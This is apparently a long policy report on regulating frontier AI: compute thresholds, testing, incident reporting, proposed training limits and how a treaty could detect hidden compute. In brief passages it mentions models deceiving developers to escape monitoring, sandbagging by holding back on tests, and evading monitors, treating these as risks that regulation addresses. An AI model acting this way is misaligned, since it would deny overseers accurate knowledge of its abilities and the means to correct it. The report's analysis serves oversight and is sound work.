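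The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. According to the opinion piece that GCSP republished, South Korea's rules use about 10^26 as a reference point, alongside a system's capability and its effect on society, and a non-binding Chinese framework has a special tier near the same level. President Biden required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. Under Trump's order of June 2026, officials choose the "covered frontier models" in a classified process.

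A fixed compute threshold covers less as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need 10^26 / 6^t FLOP after t years. The last column below shows how long that computation would take on 1,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second.

| Years from now | Compute needed for the same capability | Time on 1,000 chips |
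|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 193 days |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 32 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 days |

At this rate the compute needed falls tenfold in about 15 months. If efficiency only tripled each year, the same fall would take about 25 months, which is still short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

Developers already train important models below the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, though a reply points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have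 used more. McCandlish added that the 10^26 threshold on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That incident was one of the clearest warnings so far about loss of control, so a frontier law ought to cover it.

### Testing before release

The EU imposes the strongest duty to test. Developers of models above its threshold must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. But the AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service, so it mostly does not apply to a model that never leaves the company. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, partly fills this gap because signatories are expected to assess risks throughout a model's development.

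California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency services office. However, the law sets no standard that the assessments must meet, and it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

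China's binding rules on generative AI explicitly exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. South Korea's act applies to businesses that provide AI or services built on it, so it also appears to leave out models used only internally.

Under the American order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing, and that the only stated purpose of the 30 days is to identify covered models. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work, while the standards agency that houses the American testing institute is only consulted. It is unclear whether the early access will contribute to the institute's own evaluations.

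The accord that Trump signed with the heads or senior executives of six companies on 29 September goes further. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
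- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's first layer starts during training, so it covers models that the public may never use. Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. But it creates no legal duty. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training. The signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

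### Incident reporting

Governments agree more widely that companies should report serious incidents, but their definitions and deadlines differ. New York gives developers about 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU requires reports "without undue delay", and according to GCSP's article, China's frameworks also call for rapid reporting.

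California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's systems and, if nobody was hurt, its developer might not have to report it. Regulators would then miss an accident that could help other developers prevent a worse one.

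The reports also go to local authorities, and none of these laws requires those authorities to warn a foreign government whose networks are at risk. The channel between the US and Chinese governments could carry such a warning if the two governments agreed on what would trigger one.

### Red lines

Governments' outright prohibitions on AI mainly cover particular uses. The EU, for example, bans social scoring and some forms of manipulation. None of the EU, the United States, China or South Korea forbids companies to build a model that nobody knows how to control. The closest thing to such a rule is the voluntary promise that companies made in Seoul, under which each company sets its own limit.

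Scholefield and colleagues describe a firmer proposal, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25. Inspectors could apply that ban without judging how dangerous a model was, but it would weaken quickly as algorithms improved. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, developers could reach the banned level of capability with 10^23 FLOP after about three years, without needing the joint laboratory.

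Another proposal, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would forbid development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. This is much closer to what preventing loss of control requires. The ban would not become outdated as algorithms improved, but governments would have to agree on how to measure the risk.

### Are the rules converging?

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, argues that the United States and China are starting to converge on AI safety. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) says that the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the UAE are also adopting "complementary approaches" to the most severe risks. GCSP's article finds agreement on a compute threshold, testing before release, incident reporting and a short list of dangers.

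The evidence of agreement on the dangers is good, especially for biological and cyber misuse. The evidence of agreement on rules is much weaker, because the article counts very different things as signs of the same trend. South Korea's example is a law, but the UAE's is a framework written by the company G42, one of China's comes from a research laboratory in Shanghai, and the American threshold is in a draft bill. The article also offers Trump's June order as a model for testing, although the order doesn't directly mention testing. Strategic Foresight Group is more cautious in the report itself, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), which says that several jurisdictions are experimenting with these tools "in different combinations".

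Governments are converging on which tools to consider, but they still disagree on who must use them and when. The think tank's proposed threshold would cover only models that are trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and are far more capable than earlier ones. Even the bottom of that range would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, although the proposal allows for revision as algorithms improve. Its call for incident reports within 72 hours, which the Free Press Journal also describes, is more promising because companies that operate in several countries would benefit from having a single deadline.

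### Lower thresholds and capability tests

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects that this could burden smaller developers and help richer laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He noted that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because some frontier models used less than a tenth of 10^27 FLOP. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than most of its rivals, and so expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more.

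Sacks's worry about cost applies better to the lowest thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so some of these proposals would cover models far weaker than today's frontier models.

Governments could also lower a threshold on a schedule. To keep up with sixfold yearly progress, they would have to cut it by about 26% every two months. Each cut would bring in more developers, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn in *How to Catch a GPU* that enforcement becomes more expensive as more actors become able to break an agreement. Lower thresholds also wouldn't solve the problem that companies increasingly improve models by having them reason for longer when they answer, which doesn't add to the compute used in initial training (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond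 the Pretraining Frontier*).

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they are better at detecting possible danger than at showing that a model is safe. Even their warnings can be wrong. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Small changes in a test's wording can also alter the score. A failed test gives no reassurance if the model recognised the test and held back. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

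### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested comparing models by how well they predict text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probability p_i to each token that actually came next, its average loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)

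and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki proposes common limits that developers would not cross until people could better understand and monitor AI, for example by finding a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. Preventing loss of control seems to require this kind of conditional red line.

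Pretraining loss has an important advantage over compute as a measure, because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this loss a good candidate for one measure of progress.

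Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The figures behind them appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

- Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.
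- Companies could game it by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of the work of building new models.

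Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could produce such a set fairly easily.

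Gaming the limit would be harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give every word containing that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would have to read training code and data to catch subtler ones. Developers would also keep finding better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using, so capabilities could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because it would gain time and governments or companies could improve it later.

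Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead restrict how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. Such a limit would apply inside the company from the start. It would also lead to arguments over what counts as capability work, since research meant to make a model safer can also make it more useful. They prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work for this reason.

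The best available design would combine several of these measures. Governments could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers to examine, then require capability tests during training and again before staff start using a model. They would also compare test scores with loss, because a model whose loss fell sharply but whose scores did not rise might be hiding what it could do. The rule would also have to state which results require a developer to stop.

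### The main international instruments compared

The table includes the EU's AI Act because it binds 27 countries. "Checking" means that someone other than the developer examines whether the developer has kept its commitments.

| Instrument | Binding? | Covers leading developers? | Covers internal use? | Provides for checking? | Provides for a response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and New Delhi declarations | No | The United States and China signed, but accepted no limits on developers | No | No | No |
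| Seoul company commitments | No | Many, including one from China | Yes, since they include development | No independent inspectors | Each company promises to stop itself |
| Hiroshima code and reports | No | Several American ones, none from China | Partly | Staff check that answers are complete, not that they are true | Removal from a list |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | The United States has signed but not ratified; China has not signed | Mostly not | Members report to one another | Discussion and negotiation |
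| EU AI Act | Yes | Those that offer models in the EU | Mostly not | Yes, by the EU's AI Office | Yes, within the EU |
| UN panel and dialogue | No | No rules for developers | No | No; the panel assesses the science | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No known duties for developers | No known limits on them | No | None announced | None announced |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | Both governments take part, but developers have no duties | Undecided | No | Undecided |
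| Finnish and Norwegian call | No | Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories | Not explicitly | Proposes independent evaluators | Proposes convening states when models cross capability thresholds |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Undecided | Britain hopes to include the United States and China | Undecided | Proposes independent experts | Undecided |

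## Detecting a violation

No international agreement on AI yet has inspectors who could check compliance with a limit on development, but researchers have worked out how such checks might operate. Most of their proposals start with hardware, because large groups of AI chips are hard to hide and very few factories make the chips.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty on this basis. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to postpone superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that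 researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The training limits are much lower than the 10^26 FLOP in California's law, so they are a demanding test of what inspectors could do.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks:

- keeping monitored facilities within the rules
- bringing every new chip under monitoring
- finding hidden capacity.

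They sorted the measures in eight proposals under these headings and found that the measures concentrate on facilities already being monitored. Detection is most likely to fail with hidden computing capacity. Without a way to find it, inspectors would check only the chips that owners chose to show them.

### Inside a monitored data centre

Checks on a known data centre start with a declaration. Under the draft treaty, each government would have 120 days to list every cluster of more than 16 H100s, with its location and the chips' serial numbers. It would then update the list at least every 90 days. An operator planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would also have to show inspectors the code, the data and an estimate of the compute.

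Inspectors can already count chips and confirm that they haven't been moved. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Similar equipment could show whether anyone had moved a rack of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use now, although it requires a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous coverage.

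It is hard to tell what a chip is computing. Inspectors could measure its power, since every calculation uses energy, but some calculations use far more than others, so a meter cannot distinguish a few energy-intensive calculations from many that use less energy each. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this problem on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. It fell to about 6% when inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions.

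If the result held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the uncertainty of about 6% would equal the output of about 5,900 chips at full speed, enough to exceed 10^24 FLOP in two days. Inspectors would need other evidence to account for that computation.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, had more success identifying what kind of work a chip was doing. A sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded the chip's permitted work, and software then looked for departures from that pattern. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting. The method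 also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If that recording is corrupted, the monitor can miss training and give no sign that it has failed.

Network measurements could help too. With 2025 methods, chips training a model together exchange data much faster than chips that only answer users' questions, so inspectors could require slow connections between chips meant only for answering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a data centre, so that inspectors could later compare the record with the operator's declarations.

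Inspectors can audit declared work by rerunning some of the operator's jobs and checking that the results match. The operator may not want foreign inspectors to take its code away, so *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests building a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run these checks without exposing private data.

Chips could in principle report on their own activity, but Kimpson and colleagues note that tamper-resistant monitoring of this kind does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues expected chips secure enough for use between rival states to take two to five years to develop. Until then, the fallback is to switch chips off, because inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this first task solvable largely for that reason. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that switching chips off would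 also end the economic benefits of running existing models.

### Following new chips from the factory

Chips that have not been made yet are much easier to track than chips already sold. Inspectors could start with the few companies that production depends on, including TSMC, ASML and the only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). A registry would record each chip's progress through manufacture, testing and packaging until its installation in a monitored data centre.

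Under the draft treaty, governments would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Manufacturers already keep sales records, but governments would have to set up a registry and factory inspections.

Sales records alone are not enough. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. China also makes some AI chips, so the registry would have a large gap unless it admitted inspectors to its factories. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible for frontier chips because the manufacturing is so complex and the plants are so big.

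A working registry of AI chips would make hidden capacity much easier to deal with. Inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began, because no new ones could leave the monitored supply chain. The hidden stock would also lose value, since AI chips are typically useful for only a few years and the owner could not replace them.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

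The research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large AI data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. The second figure is higher because a company's accounts may show how many chips it owns without showing which buildings they are in.

Governments could probably find more than the 15%, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no legal power to demand answers. But Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, including 1.12 million that it attributes to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which would still be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000.

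The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* already uses satellites for this purpose. Satellites work best on large sites, because a data centre above about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100s, needs cooling towers or chiller plants that look out of place on a building of its size. The table shows how these signs become less noticeable at smaller sites, and how long each cluster would take to reach the draft treaty's limit at 40% of its maximum speed.

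| H100s | Approximate power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 100 MW | A very large site with major power lines | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts (kW) | Ordinary air conditioning | 290 days |
| 16 | 26 kW | Almost nothing | 5 years |

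The 10 MW limit rests on a single open study by Joshua Clymer, who trained software to recognise data centres in images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that observers could not rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

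People may reveal a violation that satellites miss. A large secret project needs researchers, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could be ready to use spies, whistleblowers and interviews in under a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that companies selling specialised data-centre parts could provide clues. These sources are less likely to expose small projects, which employ fewer people and buy less.

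### Ten thousand hidden H100s

Suppose that a government hides 10,000 H100s from the other parties. Each chip can perform 989 × 10^12 operations a second at the precision that the draft treaty uses as its standard. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this:

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

Suppose also that inspectors make surprise visits to this building at random times, on average once every 90 days. The chance of at least one visit during a run of t days is 1 − e^(−t/90).

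| Limit | Where it appears | Time to reach it | Chance of a visit during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Laws in California and New York | 290 days | 96% |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU's AI Act | 29 days | 28% |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty's ban on training | 3 days | 3% |
| 10^23 FLOP | Draft treaty's ban on further training of older models | 7 hours | 0.3% |
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty's requirement for approval | 42 minutes | 0.03% |

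The last column favours the inspectors because it assumes they keep visiting the building, which they would have no reason to do if they did not know about it. The times may also be too long. With the less precise arithmetic and 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, the same cluster would reach 10^24 in 1.2 days.

Routine visits could therefore help enforce a limit of 10^26 but not one of 10^24. The draft treaty addresses this by making an undeclared cluster a violation whether or not it is training anything. Inspectors would then be able to look for a violation while the government was gathering chips and preparing the building, not just during the three days of the run.

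Inspectors would still need a reason to look at a particular site and permission to enter it. Once the draft treaty's Executive Council orders an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in, which is fast enough to interrupt a three-day run if a tip arrives at the start. But the council has to agree by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries continue to gather their own intelligence. It caps these inspections at 20 a year per country, which leaves little room for speculative searches.

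Discovering a training run after it has finished is much less useful. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that it provides "information, not a warning". The owner can copy the finished model, and Barnett doubts that anyone could prove to other states that every copy was gone. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can also run on a few, so finding the model would be harder than finding the cluster that trained it.

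### Looking for smaller clusters through the grid

A government could avoid having a large, visible site by spreading its chips over many small ones. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) argues that electricity data could reveal even the small sites. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less at night than during the day, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out.

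Utilities have found loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. They did so at some 4,000 sites at the peak, and Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kW. The province's power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

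Electricity data alone would not reveal a cluster that shared a meter with a much larger user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could host a 16-chip cluster, and proposes that inspectors visit a random sample of them. If a secret project uses k sites and inspectors visit a share f of the candidate sites, their chance of missing all k is about (1 − f)^k. The table shows how many visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one secret site within two years. The first two rows follow Parshall's estimates, and the third applies the same formula to the draft treaty's limit.

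| Size of the secret run | 16-chip clusters needed to finish in about two years | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 130 | About 2,700 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 or 2 | About 90,000 to 110,000 |

The American workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large national programme could manage the first two rows. A big distributed project is the easiest to catch because inspectors need to find only one of its many sites. At 10^24 FLOP, random inspection is no longer practical.

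These figures depend on inspectors recognising a cluster whenever they visit one. Parshall also assumes that the meter data is trustworthy and excludes power generated off the grid. Those assumptions are reasonable when a government is policing its own companies, but much weaker when the government itself is cheating, since it may control the utility that supplies the data. The method could help the US government find a rogue domestic company, but it would do less to reassure US officials about a state project in China.

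### Why research is harder to check than chips

Chip limits would weaken if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so the draft treaty also restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with these research restrictions, though Scher remains uncertain how hard that would be.

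The main difficulty is that many experiments are small. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models, which found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no tool that could reliably find all such clusters. Even when inspectors find an experiment, they have to understand its code to judge whether it is forbidden, because a project to improve medical software may use much the same methods as one to improve a frontier model.

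Researchers are easier to monitor than experiments. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice if leading ones disappear from public work. Most would probably obey a law, and Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

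Scher lists 28 measures. Governments could start several quickly, including interviews, traditional intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other measures need more development. For example, AI could review a company's code for forbidden work, but inspectors would have to know that the model was competent and that nobody had tricked it.

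Secret researchers may also have to risk detection to use their results. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project would eventually want to test its ideas on a big cluster. If inspectors reviewed the training code on every monitored cluster, they could look for methods that nobody had published or declared. This would not catch a project with a big enough hidden cluster.

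AI's growing role in research makes violations harder to detect. A secret project now needs skilled people, who can talk or defect. If AI systems could do the research, it would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the field much on their own. A year later, AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. An agreement that began now would therefore have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, and using a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

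### The cost in secrecy and sovereignty

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

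AI inspections would raise similar fears of spying. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected and what they were doing. A rival could use the same information to work out how quickly the country could expand its computing power, or which sites did national security work. It could also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI.

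Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other side unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley's main remedy is monitoring systems that reveal whether a site has kept the rules and as little else as possible, and that let the inspected country see what information leaves the site. It is still conjecture that such systems would work against a state's intelligence services.

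Military sites are the hardest case. Barnett notes that a government may refuse to open one even if it contains no forbidden project, and its rivals then cannot tell whether it does. The draft treaty allows fewer foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. Armed forces may accept nothing else, but the sites that rivals are most likely to suspect would then have the weakest human oversight.

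Other countries would give up more sovereignty than the United States and China. Under the draft, any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A university in Brazil could reach that level with 16 H100s in about a week, by the drafters' estimate. It would then need permission from two foreign governments. Brazil would have a seat on the council that set the rules only if the two founding members invited it.

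Checks on research would also intrude on individuals. Scher lists measures such as monitoring software on researchers' computers and lie detector tests, and warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### How much confidence is justified

Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into force at once. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It is much less optimistic about detailed rules for AI in weapons, where political barriers are severe. Tools for counting chips would not show whether an army had let software choose its targets.

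Optimism about detection is reasonable for very large projects. A training run that needs tens of thousands of chips for months leaves many traces, and an evader would have to hide all of them from satellites, suppliers and its own staff. Most of the tools for finding such a project already exist.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that rival states could detect each other's violations. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each government enforces the rules properly at home, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other. The best results on power measurement come from one chip running a small model in a laboratory. Monitoring a data centre would require the same reliability across thousands of chips, even when an operator with a state's resources is trying to evade detection.

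The draft treaty also has a gap for small clusters. It bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, but on its own assumptions about speed, the largest unmonitored cluster could pass that limit in 73 days. Since developers have published many powerful open-weight models, someone with 16 chips could break the rule without building a hidden data centre.

Detection will also get harder as algorithms improve. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites reliably find. If a dangerous model now takes that many chips, 1,000 could be enough in about two years at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, and in less than seven months at the fastest. Restrictions on research could slow this progress, but inspectors would find them the hardest part of the agreement to check.

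Governments can start registering chips before they agree on a limit. Each year without a registry adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

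## What happened when earlier treaties were broken

Finding a violation helps only if governments then act on it. In past cases both steps often took years, and the violator sometimes finished its work before governments acted.

### What 224 studies found

In 2022 a team led by the legal scholar Steven Hoffman published the first systematic review of whether treaties work, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier explains that only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

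*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit overall. The paper also links the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments joined for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for breaking it.

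Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, which is discouraging for arrangements like the Hiroshima reports.

Trade treaties worked with or without formal penalties. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* gives a likely reason. Members of a trade agreement exchange concessions, which they can withdraw from a partner that cheats. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. For disarmament, where one state's cheating can endanger everyone, the article stresses independent inspection.

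Treaties also did better when fewer countries negotiated them. Poirier and Hoffman report that studies found larger effects when they measured them at signing rather than at ratification or entry into force. The attention around a negotiation may therefore matter more than the law it produces.

One of several reasons to be cautious about these results is that a weak one can mean that a treaty failed, or only that researchers had too little data. To compare outcomes as different as vaccination rates and trade flows, the study converted each one to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If a treaty raised vaccination by 2 percentage points and the standard error was also 2, Z would be 1, too low to count as statistically significant. With more data and a standard error of 0.5, the same effect would give a Z of 4.

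Governments also choose which treaties to join. Some join because they already meant to behave well, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. Treaties on the hardest problems may do more good than their results suggest. Negotiators may also include penalties mainly where members already agree, so the penalties would be a sign of a workable treaty and not the cause of its success. The team published its protocol beforehand, including the comparison by enforcement mechanism, so it didn't pick that comparison after seeing the results, but this does not remove the selection problem.

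Different methods can also produce different results for the same treaty. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites an earlier analysis by Simmons that found a weak beneficial effect on one type of vaccination. Statistics are a poor guide to the effects of treaties meant to prevent rare events. More than 50 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect, only nine states have nuclear weapons, but nobody can observe how many would have them without the treaty.

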